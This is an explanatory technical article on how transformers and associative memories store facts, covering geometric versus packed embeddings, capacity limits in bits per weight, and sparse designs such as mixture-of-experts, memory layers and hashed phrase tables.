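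Each training step changes V by an amount proportional to CV, where

C = (D⁻¹A − P) + (D⁻¹A − P)ᵀ

Here D⁻¹A contains the correct probabilities, which are shared equally among a node's neighbours, and P contains the model's current ones. C therefore measures how far the predictions are from the truth. Training then proceeds roughly as follows:

1. At the start, the embeddings are random and nearly at right angles, so each node has by far its highest dot product with itself. If the embeddings are long enough, the model predicts that every node is its own neighbour. C is then approximately the negative of a normalised Laplacian.
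2. Multiplying by this matrix shrinks every pattern in the embeddings except the one that is constant across the graph. Patterns in which neighbours have very different values shrink fastest.
3. As the embeddings become less orthogonal, the predictions improve and the shrinking slows. It stops first for the patterns that vary most slowly along the graph.
4. The fast patterns have mostly disappeared by then. Only the slow ones remain, and C no longer changes them, so training comes to rest.

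On a 15-node cycle, the slowest patterns are a sine and a cosine wave that each go round the cycle once. At the start, the fastest zigzag shrinks about 23 times as quickly as these waves. The model's embeddings had 100 dimensions, but after training it kept only these two waves, which place the nodes on a circle. This preference for a few slow patterns is called spectral bias. Earlier theories typically explained it by a narrow layer, a penalty on weights or training examples that span several steps, but this model had none of these.

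The result resembles the circle of months in word embeddings, but forms differently. In the simplified word2vec model, training adds directions one at a time, strongest first, so stopping early leaves out the weaker ones. In Node2Vec, longer training removes the weaker ones. This explanation is partly empirical, because the researchers observed but could not prove that the main matrices keep the same eigenvectors throughout training. They also note that very long training may collapse the embeddings onto the constant pattern.

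The small transformers' maps resembled those of Node2Vec but were less tidy, partly because a deeper network can also use zigzag patterns, which place neighbours far apart. A purely geometric memory gives each node a high score with itself. In the rail network, Red 3 scores 5.05 with itself, more than with its true neighbour. A zigzag pattern with a negative strength lowers that score. When the researchers added training examples in which each node was its own neighbour, the zigzags largely disappeared.

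Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that transformers have the same spectral bias, mixed with some associative memory. The Node2Vec analysis can't test this, because it leaves out the competition between the two. Nobody yet knows how much of a graph a transformer stores in each way, or which properties of the graph and the training determine this.

### Perfect recall without a map

Other experiments found much less geometry. Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, trained eight-layer transformers on 60-node graphs until the models recalled the edges almost perfectly. They then measured the rank correlation between how far apart nodes were in the graph and how far apart they were in the final layer. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of distances were in the same order.

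| Graph | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Chain | 0.04 |
| Cycle | 0.04 |
| Random links, three per node | 0.33 |
| Small-world network | 0.63 |

A small-world network has mostly local links and a few random shortcuts. Reddy and colleagues argue that a map appears only when the nodes play sufficiently different roles in the graph. In a cycle, every node plays the same role, so the task doesn't favour any particular arrangement.

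The result for the cycle is weaker evidence than it looks. Its links ran in one direction, so a node was one step from its successor but 59 steps from its predecessor. Even a perfect circle, which places both at the same distance, would have a correlation of zero over all ordered pairs. This problem doesn't affect the chain, where a straight line would have scored 1. The chain and cycle also scored well below the small-world network when the links ran both ways.

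Noroozizadeh and colleagues mostly examined the token embeddings, whereas Reddy and colleagues' main results come from the final layer, where the model must produce the next node. The experiments therefore don't directly contradict each other, but they show that a transformer can memorise a graph without arranging its final layer as a map.

### Answers packed into the subject's embedding

Most facts about the world don't form a map of this kind. France has a capital, a language and a currency, so the right answer depends on the relation. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied N subjects with R relations each. For each relation, they matched subjects to answers at random, so there was no pattern to learn.

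They proved that a one-layer transformer can store all these facts with embeddings of only

d = 6R log₂N + 1

dimensions, or O(R log N), and with an MLP whose width also grows in proportion to R log N. The construction works in three steps:

1. Give each possible answer a code of 6 log₂N numbers, each +1 or −1. A subject's embedding is a row of R such codes. France's might contain the codes for Paris, French and the euro.
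2. The relation's embedding contains only its number, j. Attention adds it to the subject's embedding, so the MLP receives all the answers together with the number of the one it needs.
3. For each block ℓ, the MLP computes a penalty of 2|j − ℓ|. It replaces each number x in the block by ReLU(x − penalty) − ReLU(−x − penalty). The penalty is 0 for the requested block, which passes through unchanged. For every other block it is at least 2, which turns all the numbers into 0.

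With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the formula gives 1,153 dimensions. Doubling the number of subjects adds only 96. Ravfogel and colleagues call each subject's embedding a superposition of its answers. The term also fits in its usual sense, because the 65,536 combinations of relation and answer far outnumber the dimensions.

The MLP is small because it contains no facts, but the embedding table has a row for every subject, and each row contains R answers. The total number of parameters is therefore similar to that of an associative memory, as Ravfogel and colleagues point out. They trained a 128-dimensional model that recalled all 65,536 facts, with 524,288 numbers in its input embedding table and about 131,000 weights in its MLP. Storing facts in the table does reduce computation, since the model reads only one row of the table for each token but uses the whole MLP every time. Some newer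 architectures extend this idea by adding embedding tables at every layer.

The trained models matched the theory in several ways. For each relation, the researchers fitted a linear map from the subject embeddings to the answers and tested it on subjects they had left out. The map was almost always right when the model had enough dimensions. Because the facts were random, the other subjects carried no information about these answers, so the embeddings must have contained them. When the researchers trained models with frozen random embeddings instead, the maps did no better than chance.

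They then replaced all the facts with new random ones and used the linear maps to calculate new subject embeddings that contained the new answers. They kept the rest of the model, including the MLP, frozen. The model recalled many of the new facts without further training. An MLP that had stored the old facts would have failed, so this is the best evidence that the MLP had learned to select answers rather than store them.

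They also measured how many dimensions a model needed for 95% accuracy with eight relations and between 128 and 32,768 subjects. With trainable embeddings, this number grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects. With frozen embeddings, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects if the MLP's width was fixed, and to the square root of the number of subjects if the MLP grew with the embeddings.

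This kind of geometry can store facts in the embeddings without placing them along the principal components, the directions of greatest variance. If subjects and answers are matched at random, the matrix for each relation has a single 1 in every row and column, so all its singular values are equal and no direction is strongest. The same is true of the table that combines all the relations. With 4,096 subjects, the best approximation of this table with 128 directions would capture only about 3% of its squared content, yet the trained model with 128 dimensions recalled every fact.

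### Readable answers in pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for this structure in five pretrained language models, the largest with 14 billion weights. They fitted linear maps from the activations at a subject's name to the output vector for the answer's first token. They ran a similar test on three of the models with T-REx, a set of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, keeping only the facts each model knew. In the best layer, the map ranked the right token first in 53–55% of cases, compared with 14–18% for always choosing the most common answer.

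These results are correlational and also fit associative memory. The answers were easiest to read about three-quarters of the way through the models, so earlier MLP layers could have looked them up and added them to the residual stream, as Meng and colleagues' account of factual recall suggests. The facts were also not random, so the maps could have derived some answers from related information. They gave the right language for about 85% of people but the right birthplace for only 30–40%, as one would expect if many names suggest a language. The tests show that subject activations often contain answers in an easily readable form, but they don't show where the weights store those answers.

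### What geometry makes easier and harder

The rail network and the subject embeddings both count as geometric memory, but they have different strengths. In a map, facts about different stations combine to give distances that no single fact contains. The model can then do some chains of reasoning easily by comparing positions instead of following each link. This also suggests how a model might connect information from different parts of its training data, although Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested this only on artificial graphs.

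A model can't use nearness to answer every question that combines several facts. To find the mother of someone's wife, it has to follow two different relations in the right order. Ravfogel and colleagues show that a model could store the answer to every chain of k relations in each subject's embedding, but the embedding would then need about Rᵏ log N dimensions. With 16 relations, there are 65,536 chains of length four. Alternatively, an MLP could look up one fact after another, which takes a width proportional to NR in their construction.

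Chain of thought, in which a model writes down intermediate answers, avoids this problem. Once the model has written the wife's name, it can read her embedding and select her mother. In tests with 2,048 subjects, models with trainable embeddings and chain of thought were almost perfect even with four steps and 16 relations. Without chain of thought, accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps and relations grew.

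The main drawback of a map is that recall becomes approximate. A model that relied only on the two-dimensional rail map would wrongly list Red 3 as a neighbour of Red 1. The same mechanism that infers true connections can therefore produce false ones. This also happened with the canary and the salmon, when the strongest shared directions gave both animals the same score for flying.

Models with packed subject embeddings make a different kind of error. When Ravfogel and colleagues gave a model too few dimensions for its facts, the model got 59% of them right. In 84% of its errors, it gave the right subject's answer to a different relation, as if it had named the language of France when asked for the capital. A model with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy did this in 39% of its errors. The rate expected by chance is 0.4%.

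How easily a fact can be edited also depends on the kind of geometry. Suppose the railway moves Red 3 to the end of the Blue line. In an associative memory with orthogonal embeddings, this edit removes one link from W and adds another. In the map, the embedding of Red 3 has to move, which changes its scores with all the Red and Blue stations, not just with its old and new neighbours. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that such dependencies make knowledge harder to edit or remove, and cite Nishi and colleagues, who found that models that have memorised cyclic graphs are difficult to edit. Packed embeddings may be easier to edit. When Ravfogel and colleagues changed the part of a subject's embedding that contained one answer, the model mostly gave the new answer, while its answers for the other relations stayed the same.

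## How many bits a weight can hold

Dense storage seems to waste capacity because each fact adds noise to the recall of every other. To check, we need to know the most the weights could hold. Mathematicians now know this limit exactly for a single matrix, the simplest associative memory, so we can compare it with what a plain table and trained transformers hold.

### How much noise the other facts make

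Suppose that an outer-product memory W links p random keys to p random values, all of them vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. When we query it with the first key, k₁, the score of candidate value vⱼ is

the sum of (vⱼ·vᵢ)(kᵢ·k₁) over all stored pairs i.

For the right answer, v₁, the term for the first pair equals 1 and all the other terms are interference. Each interference term is the product of two dot products between random directions, both typically about 1/√d, so it is about 1/d. With random signs, p such terms add up to about √p/d, which is the standard deviation of the noise, σ. A wrong answer's score has no signal, and its noise is about the same as long as p is much larger than d.

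A particular wrong answer seldom wins, but there are p − 1 of them. The probability that a normally distributed number exceeds t standard deviations is roughly e^(−t²/2), so about p e^(−t²/2) of the wrong answers score that high. This number falls to one at t = √(2 ln p), where ln is the natural logarithm. The highest wrong score is therefore about σ√(2 ln p), and recall starts to fail when it reaches 1:

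(√p/d) × √(2 ln p) = 1, or p ln p / d² = 1/2.

With 1,000 dimensions, this happens at about 46,500 associations. The noise then has a standard deviation of 0.216, and the highest wrong score is about 4.6 times that.

The right answer's score is also noisy, although this calculation treats it as exactly 1. Among tens of thousands of facts, a few right answers will have unusually low scores. To recall every fact, the right answer must outscore the wrong one in all of about p² comparisons. The difference between two noisy scores has a standard deviation of √2σ, and the smallest of p² differences lies about 2√(ln p) standard deviations below the average difference, which is 1. Setting √2σ × 2√(ln p) equal to 1 gives p ln p / d² = 1/8, or about 13,200 associations in 1,000 dimensions.

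Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved that below this limit the outer-product sum, or Hebbian rule, recalls every pair with high probability. An earlier proof by Nichani and colleagues guaranteed this only if d² exceeded some multiple of p(ln p)⁴.

### The best possible matrix

Other matrices can recall every pair up to p ln p / d² = 1/2. Above this threshold, almost certainly no matrix can recall every pair. Giorlandino and colleagues calculated the threshold with methods from statistical physics, for a simplified problem in which each key has its own set of wrong answers. Barnfield and colleagues proved it for the original problem, in the limit of large d and p.

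A rough count explains the form of the limit. A random matrix maps any one key to its right answer with probability 1/p, and maps all p keys correctly with probability about (1/p)ᵖ, or e^(−p ln p). The matrix has only d² adjustable numbers, so p ln p can grow no faster than d².

In 1,000 dimensions, the best matrix holds 3.5 times as many pairs as the Hebbian rule can recall without error. Giorlandino and colleagues explained the difference by examining the scores in trained matrices. Wrong answers' scores still follow a normal distribution, as under the Hebbian rule, but right answers' scores vary little and sit just above the highest wrong score. Under the Hebbian rule, right answers' scores vary widely. At the rule's limit of 1/8, their average must be twice the highest wrong score for even the lowest of them to exceed it, so most are much higher than necessary.

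The proof by Barnfield and colleagues builds a memory that avoids this waste:

1. Set aside some of the dimensions of the keys and values.
2. Store all the pairs in the remaining dimensions with the Hebbian rule.
3. Find the pairs whose right answer doesn't win by a safe margin. Below the limit, these are a vanishing share of the total.
4. Store only those pairs in the reserved dimensions, each with a strength that makes up for its shortfall.

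So few pairs use the reserved dimensions that they barely interfere with one another. The Hebbian rule therefore fails between 1/8 and 1/2 only because of a few exceptional pairs, at least in very large memories. The construction isn't practical, because the reserved share of the dimensions shrinks extremely slowly as the memory grows. With 46,500 pairs, it would still be 74%.

To show that no matrix W can exceed the limit, Barnfield and colleagues write recall as a list of inequalities. For each key, W must give the right answer a higher score than each wrong answer. Above the limit, they can multiply these inequalities by positive numbers and add them up so that W cancels out. This leaves 0 > 0, so no W can satisfy them all.

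The limit assumes normally distributed embeddings, but these can vary more along some directions than others. Giorlandino and colleagues point out that W can undo this unevenness as long as the embeddings vary at least somewhat in every direction. Strong principal components in the embeddings therefore don't lower the limit by themselves. The best matrix also has singular values that cover a broad range, so its strength isn't concentrated in a few directions.

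Giorlandino and colleagues also studied matrices that are the product of two thinner ones, as in a two-layer network without a nonlinearity. With a bottleneck of width d/4, the two layers contain half as many numbers as a full matrix, but the maximum p ln p / d² falls by only 38%, from 0.50 to 0.31.

### The same facts in a plain table

Choosing one of p answers takes log₂ p bits, so each of the 46,500 associations contains about 15.5 bits, for a total of 0.72 million bits. The matrix has a million weights, so it stores 0.72 bits per weight. This number is the same for every matrix size, because p log₂ p / d² equals 1/(2 ln 2) at the limit. A larger memory holds fewer facts per weight, because each right answer has to be distinguished from more wrong ones, but each fact carries more information.

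These limits are for very large memories, and real memories approach them slowly as they grow. From a simpler model, Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a corrected limit, d² = p(2 ln p − 3 ln ln p). In 1,000 dimensions, this gives about 67,000 pairs, or 1.07 bits per weight. In their simulations, the fitted coefficient of ln ln p was −2.97, close to the conjectured −3.

Accepting a less precise answer doesn't raise the number of bits per weight much either. Barnfield and colleagues also calculated how many pairs a matrix can hold if the right answer only has to rank near the top and a vanishing share of keys may fail. By their formula, a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix can place the right answer in the top 1% for about 123,000 pairs. Narrowing the choice to 1% of the candidates provides only 6.6 bits per pair, so the matrix stores about 0.82 bits per weight.

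A plain table could store the original 46,500 facts in about 0.72 million bits by listing each answer's number in a fixed order of keys. A million 16-bit weights take up 16 million bits, 22 times as much. Neither figure includes the embeddings. So a dense memory can hold as many facts as any matrix of its size and still use less than 5% of its physical memory.

The precision of the weights causes most of this gap. If we keep only the sign of each weight in a Hebbian memory, the signal-to-noise ratio is multiplied by √(2/π), or about 0.8, and the limit on p ln p by the square of that, 2/π, or about 0.64. Every fact is still spread over every weight, but in a very large memory each one-bit weight would hold about 0.46 bits, if we accept errors on a small share of the pairs.

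If the query is only close to a stored key, multiplying it by the matrix W still gives roughly the right value, whereas a table needs a separate method for finding the right row.

### Does sparse coding raise the limit?

Earlier research on neural memories seems to favour sparse patterns. The 1982 Hopfield network instead stores dense ones, in which about half of its N units are "on" and the rest are "off". Each unit is connected to all the others, and the network can restore a stored pattern from a damaged version. With the Hebbian rule, it can store about 0.14N patterns of N bits each. It has about N² connections, so this comes to about 0.14 bits per connection.

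Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins had described a memory for sparse patterns in 1969, with connections that can only be 0 or 1. It works as follows:

1. Each key turns on k of N input units, and each value turns on k of N output units.
2. To store a pair, the network sets the connection from every active input to every active output to 1. Connections that are already 1 stay as they are.
3. To recall a value, it turns on every output that has a connection of 1 from all k active inputs.

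The memory stores the most information per connection when half of its connections are 1, after about 0.69 N²/k² pairs have been stored. An output that should stay off then has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of turning on by mistake. With k = log₂ N, there is about one such mistake per recall. Each value contains roughly k log₂ N = k² bits, so the memory holds about 0.69 N² bits in its N² connections, or ln 2 ≈ 0.69 bits per connection.

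Smaller networks fall short of this. A network with 1,000 units, 10 of them active, stores about 6,900 pairs of 78 bits each, or 0.54 bits per connection. Each connection needs only one bit of physical memory, so the network still uses more than half of its memory.

The Willshaw network holds about five times as much per connection as the Hopfield network, but the two differ in both their patterns and their learning rule. To separate these effects, we need to know how much the best possible weights could store with each kind of pattern. Elizabeth Gardner calculated this in 1988 for a single neuron that has to answer yes or no to each random pattern in a list. If half of the answers are "yes", the best weights can store two patterns per connection, which is 2 bits per weight. As "yes" becomes rarer, the neuron can store more patterns, but each answer carries less information, and the limit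 falls towards 0.72 bits per weight.

| Memory | How the weights are set | Possible weights | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense patterns (Hopfield) | Hebbian rule | Many values | 0.14 |
| Dense patterns (Gardner's limit) | Best possible | Any number | 2 |
| Dense patterns (Krauth and Mézard's limit) | Best possible | +1 or −1 | 0.83 |
| Very sparse patterns (Gardner's limit) | Best possible | Any number | 0.72 |
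| Very sparse patterns (Willshaw) | Switch on when both units are active | 0 or 1 | 0.69 |

Sparse coding lowers the maximum number of bits a weight can hold, but it lets a simple learning rule get close to that maximum. Even with one-bit weights, the best dense memory holds more bits per weight than the Willshaw network, although finding those weights is hard.

The best linear associative memory stores 0.72 bits per weight, the same as Gardner's limit for sparse patterns. The two match because choosing one answer out of p is like turning on one unit out of p, so the memory's output is in effect extremely sparse. This sparsity is also why the Hebbian rule, in a very large memory, recalls all but a small share of the pairs right up to the limit.

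### Two bits per weight in trained transformers

A transformer has many layers, nonlinearities and trainable embeddings, so the limit for a single matrix doesn't apply to it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured a transformer's capacity on invented biographies. Each person has a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Specifying these attributes takes about 47.6 bits per person. The working city adds no bits because the employer determines it.

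They calculated the stored bits from the model's loss on the names and attributes, ignoring the rest of each sentence. This method also counts partly learned facts. With 200 possible birth cities, for example, a model that has stored nothing about a person's birth city assigns the right one a probability of 1/200. If it assigns 1/2 instead, it has stored 6.6 of the 7.6 bits needed to identify the city.

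Models that saw each fact 1,000 times during training stored about 2 bits per weight at their peak, and none exceeded 2.3. This held for wide and narrow models with 1 million to 500 million weights, and for datasets describing 10,000 to 10 million people. Even removing all the MLP layers made little difference, so attention layers can store facts too. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, the models could also answer most questions about the other half, which shows they had not just memorised sentences.

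Allen-Zhu and Li also reduced the precision of the trained models' weights. With 8-bit weights, the models still stored 2 bits of knowledge per weight, a quarter of the memory the weights took up. With 4-bit weights, they stored only 0.7 bits per weight.

A plain table of a million people's biographies, including their names, takes about 55 million bits. Based on Allen-Zhu and Li's results, a transformer with about 30 million weights can learn these biographies almost perfectly. At 8 bits per weight, the transformer takes up 4.4 times as much memory as the table, but it can answer questions about the people in English.

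These models trained on almost nothing but facts that they saw many times. With only 100 exposures per fact, they stored about 1 bit per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li then replaced seven-eighths of the training text with "junk" biographies, which covered so many other people that each appeared less than once on average. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. When each useful biography started with a special marker, they stored half as much. So a model trained on the web may store much less than 2 bits per weight even if it has room for more.

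### Why another experiment found 3.6 bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on sequences of 64 tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence 704. They then measured how much shorter a description of the data could be when it used the trained model. This saving rose as they added sequences until it reached a plateau, which they took as the model's capacity.

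The models' storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. One model with 6.86 million weights held about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 complete sequences. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit weights raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight. These figures are lower limits on capacity, since training may not find the best weights.

| Memory | Bits stored per weight | Physical bits per weight | Share of physical memory used |
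|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear matrix | 0.72 | 16 | 5% |
| Willshaw network with 1,000 units | 0.54 | 1 | 54% |
| Transformer, biographies | 2 | 16 | 13% |
| Transformer, biographies | 2 | 8 | 25% |
| Transformer, biographies | 0.7 | 4 | 18% |
| Transformer, random tokens | 3.5 | 16 | 22% |
| Transformer, random tokens | 3.8 | 32 | 12% |

Allen-Zhu and Li found the lower figure of 2 bits per weight before they quantised anything (converted the weights to lower precision), although Morris and colleagues say it came from an estimate based on quantisation. Partial credit doesn't explain the difference either, since both groups calculated stored bits from the models' probabilities.

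The amount of training may matter more. Morris and colleagues trained each model on about 2 billion sequences, so a dataset just large enough to fill their 6.86-million-weight model would repeat about 57,000 times, compared with 1,000 exposures for the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that longer training would have raised their figure, but capacity doubled between 100 and 1,000 exposures.

The tasks also differ. A model trained on biographies has to learn English sentences, which the count leaves out, and recognise the same fact in many wordings. A model trained on random tokens only has to continue a fixed sequence, and the count includes every token. The random-token models were also much smaller, with at most about 20 million weights. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes to the difference.

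*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) objects that both figures hold for particular dataset sizes and don't show how capacity grows with the amount of data. The objection is weaker for the biographies, where the 2-bit figure held over a thousandfold range of sizes. The paper finds that the smallest width that allows perfect recall grows with the logarithm of the number of items. As with packed subject embeddings, this need not contradict a fixed number of bits per weight, because the embedding table can grow too.

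When Morris and colleagues switched to real text, the models at first memorised individual passages. Once the data exceeded their capacity, they memorised less of each passage and got better at predicting new text. One explanation is that a full model has to share information between passages. If so, limited capacity leads a model to develop shared structure that also makes similar facts easy to confuse.

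### Obscure facts and model size

Random data can show how much a model is able to store, but not how much a real model knows. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) tests real models' knowledge with 1,400 questions, ranging from well-known facts to ones that even the largest models mostly get wrong. The harder questions cover facts that are difficult to guess from other knowledge, such as the founding year of a little-known institution or the field of a rarely cited computer scientist. Even if a model can narrow a founding year to the period since 1500, it needs another 9 bits to store the exact year.

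Across 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Among models of the same size, accuracy rose by an estimated 0.13 points for each month later a model was released, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If knowledge had improved as fast as performance on reasoning tests, the gain would have been about 1.3 points per month.

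One would expect this result if each weight can hold only a limited number of bits and better training methods can't raise that limit much. But the study doesn't measure bits per weight. Bojie Li takes a range of 2 to 4 bits from the two earlier experiments. The result also doesn't show that the models are full. Larger models may know more because they learn faster or train on more text. The study also counts a refusal to answer as not knowing, which lowers the scores of some cautious recent models.

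### Fact-storing layers without training

If we could write down the weights of an MLP layer directly, we would know exactly how it stores its facts. Garcia and colleagues do this for a gated layer, a type common in current language models, in which two versions of the input multiply each other. The simplest version of their recipe has three steps:

1. Choose two random matrices, A and G, that each turn a key with d dimensions into m numbers.
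2. For each key k, multiply Ak and Gk number by number. The result, φ(k), is the pattern of neuron activations for that key.
3. Add up the outer products of the values with these patterns, and use the sum as the layer's output matrix.

The layer is then an outer-product memory whose keys are the activation patterns. On average, the dot product of two patterns is the square of the dot product of the original keys. An overlap of 0.28, as between France and Japan in the earlier example, becomes about 0.08. But the random matrices add noise of about 1/√m to each overlap, and for random keys this noise dominates.

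The rest of the calculation works as it did for the single matrix, with m·d in place of d². For F facts, the worst interference is proportional to √(F ln F / (md)), so the number of weights has to grow in proportion to F ln F. Unlike the single matrix, the layer can store more facts without wider embeddings if it has more neurons.

A layer inside a transformer needs more than positive margins, where every right answer outscores every wrong one, because the attention layer before it passes on a query that only approximates the stored key. Garcia and colleagues inserted trained fact-storing layers into a small transformer and found that a layer could recall every fact on its own while the transformer still made mistakes. The transformer became accurate only once the right answers outscored the wrong ones by a clear margin. Garcia, Liu and colleagues report in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* that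 the distance between query and key has to stay below about √(d/(F ln F)), so a fuller memory tolerates less noise. The best linear matrix would be fragile in the same way, because at its limit the right answers barely outscore the wrong ones.

Clustered embeddings also make this construction less efficient. If the stored keys overlap twice as much as random ones, the interference doubles and the layer needs up to four times as many weights. Part of this increase comes from the simple learning rule. A second version of the construction corrects for correlations among the activation patterns, and a third fits all the matrices to the data by least squares.

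Garcia and colleagues say their layers store facts at the "information-theoretically optimal rate", which describes only how the number of weights grows with the number of facts. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, a counting argument like the one that limits computation in superposition shows that any memory able to store every assignment of F answers to F keys needs at least some constant multiple of F log F weights. The construction matches this growth, but the rate counts as optimal whatever the constant is. For example, a million facts, each with a million possible answers, contain about 20 million bits. One method might need 10 million weights to store them and another 100 million, and both could have the optimal rate.

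In practice, the least-squares version needs 6 to 10 times as many weights as a layer trained by gradient descent to store the same facts. An earlier construction by Nichani and colleagues needs 10 to 104 times as many as the least-squares version. The optimal rate assumes weights with unlimited precision. With limited precision, Garcia and colleagues can only guarantee that the total number of physical bits is within a further logarithmic factor of the minimum.

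## What dense storage costs and what sparse designs save

Even if dense weights hold as many facts as possible, recalling one fact may take a lot of computation, learning it may take many repetitions, and changing it may damage others. Engineers have tried to fix all three problems with sparse designs.

### Sixteen gigabytes for eight bits

Choosing one capital out of 200 takes less than eight bits of information. A dense model with 8 billion weights uses almost all of them to produce the answer. At 16 bits per weight, it reads about 16 gigabytes and does about 16 billion additions and multiplications for a single token. A system that serves many users at once can share one read of the weights among those users, but it has to repeat the arithmetic for every token.

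The most common remedy is a mixture of experts, which replaces one MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, the layer works as follows:

1. A small matrix called the router multiplies the token's vector and gives each expert a score.
2. The layer selects the few experts with the highest scores.
3. Only those experts process the vector, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores.

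Each expert is an ordinary dense network, so the facts inside it still share weights. The layer is sparse only in that the model uses few of its weights for each token.

Allen-Zhu and Li used their invented biographies to test how using only some of a model's weights for each token affects storage. A model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its weights per token, yet a dense model with the same total number of weights could store only 1.3 times as much. The 32-expert model therefore stored almost nine times as many bits per weight used on a token as the dense model did. Such models often perform worse than dense ones with the same total number of weights, but this result suggests that limited storage capacity isn't the main reason.

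### Memory layers

A memory layer is sparser still. It holds many slots, each with trainable key and value vectors, and reads only the few values whose keys best match the token. Finding those keys is difficult because comparing the token with a million keys would take as much computation as a very wide MLP layer.

*Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) solved this by building each key from two halves. With 1,024 first halves and 1,024 second halves, there are 1,048,576 possible keys, one for each slot. A lookup has four steps:

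1. The layer turns the token's vector into a query and splits it in half.
2. It compares each half of the query with the 1,024 half-keys in the matching list.
3. It keeps the best k half-keys from each list, adds up the scores of all k² combinations, and selects the best k.
4. It reads the values in those k slots and adds them up, giving higher scores more weight.

The search takes about a thousandth of the arithmetic needed to compare against every full key, and it still finds exactly the right slots. A half-key outside the best k in its list can't be part of any of the best k combinations, because replacing it with any of those k half-keys would give a better combination. A 12-layer transformer with one such memory outperformed a 24-layer transformer and ran twice as fast.

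Berges, Oğuz and colleagues extended the method to 128 billion memory weights in *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024). They replaced three of a model's MLP layers with memory layers that share one set of slots. The table shows scores on two sets of factual questions. The first four models have the same 1.3-billion-weight base and use almost the same computation per token.

| Model | Total weights | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
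|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 |
| Mixture of 4 experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 |
| Memory with 1 million slots | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 |
| Memory with 64 million slots | 138.7 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama 2 7B (dense) | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 |

With the largest memory, the small model came close to Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA using a tenth of the training computation, but it needed about 20 times as many weights. Memory layers save computation by using more storage, so they aren't evidence that dense weights waste space.

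The comparison with mixture-of-experts models is less convincing because Berges and colleagues used only four experts and assigned tokens to them by one method in training and another in testing.

### Looking up phrases in a table

A memory layer still has to compute a query and search for keys. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, avoid the search by using the text itself as the address. Their design, called Engram, comes from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Peking University. It works as follows:

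1. It merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space.
2. At each position, it takes the phrases formed by the last two and the last three tokens.
3. Eight hash functions turn each phrase into eight row numbers, one for each of eight tables. A hash function is a fixed calculation that scatters phrases over the rows as if at random.
4. It reads those 16 rows and joins them into one vector, e.
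5. It adds a value computed from e to the residual stream, multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1.

The gate is needed because the rows depend only on the last few tokens, whatever the rest of the text is about. It is

α = σ(h·k/√d)

where h is the normalised residual stream, k is a normalised key computed from e, d is their dimension, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If the retrieved information doesn't fit the context, the gate can nearly close.

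The row numbers depend only on the text, so the system can fetch the rows from ordinary computer memory while the earlier layers are still running. A table with 100 billion weights slowed a dense model with 8 billion weights by only 2.8%. A mixture of experts can't fetch its weights this early, because its router chooses the experts using the token's current activations.

Cheng and colleagues trained four models on the same text, each with 3.8 billion weights active per token. TriviaQA and PopQA test factual knowledge, and many PopQA questions are about obscure people and things. MMLU consists of exam questions, and BBH mostly tests reasoning.

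| Model | Total weights | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 4.1 billion | 33.0 | 15.1 | 48.6 | 42.8 |
| Experts only | 26.7 billion | 48.8 | 19.2 | 57.4 | 50.9 |
| Experts and a 5.7-billion-weight table | 26.7 billion | 50.7 | 19.4 | 60.4 | 55.9 |
| Experts and an 18.5-billion-weight table | 39.5 billion | 51.8 | 21.2 | 60.6 | 57.5 |

Most of the gain in factual recall came from adding experts. Replacing some experts with a table of the same size barely changed the PopQA score but improved reasoning by five points. Cheng and colleagues attribute the reasoning improvement to the early layers, which in an ordinary model must assemble names from their tokens. In an example they cite from earlier research, a model needed about six layers to get from "Wales" to "Diana, Princess of Wales". A table can supply information about the whole phrase at once. The activations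 at layer 5 of the model with the table were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the model without it.

The table took over much of the factual storage. When the researchers switched it off in a trained model, scores on factual tests fell to 29–44% of their former level, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81–93%. The TriviaQA score fell from 50.7 to about 15. But the model with experts alone scored 48.8, so the experts can store most of these facts when trained without a table. The drop after switching off the table shows where this model stores its facts, but it is much larger than the improvement in factual learning that the table provides.

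### Large tables and small ones

By autumn 2026, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next included such tables. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, found that setting DeepSeek's tables to zero reduced its PopQA score from 52.4 to about 15.6. The tables take up 203 gigabytes, 40% of the model's file. For each token, the model reads 24 rows of 256 numbers in each of two layers, which comes to about 12 kilobytes.

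The tables matter most for rare names. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", one of the gates was 0.035 at the word "The" and 0.20 to 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". In a large sample of text, the phrase ending in "The" appeared about half a million times, while each phrase ending in a token of "Pianoplayers" appeared at most 15 times.

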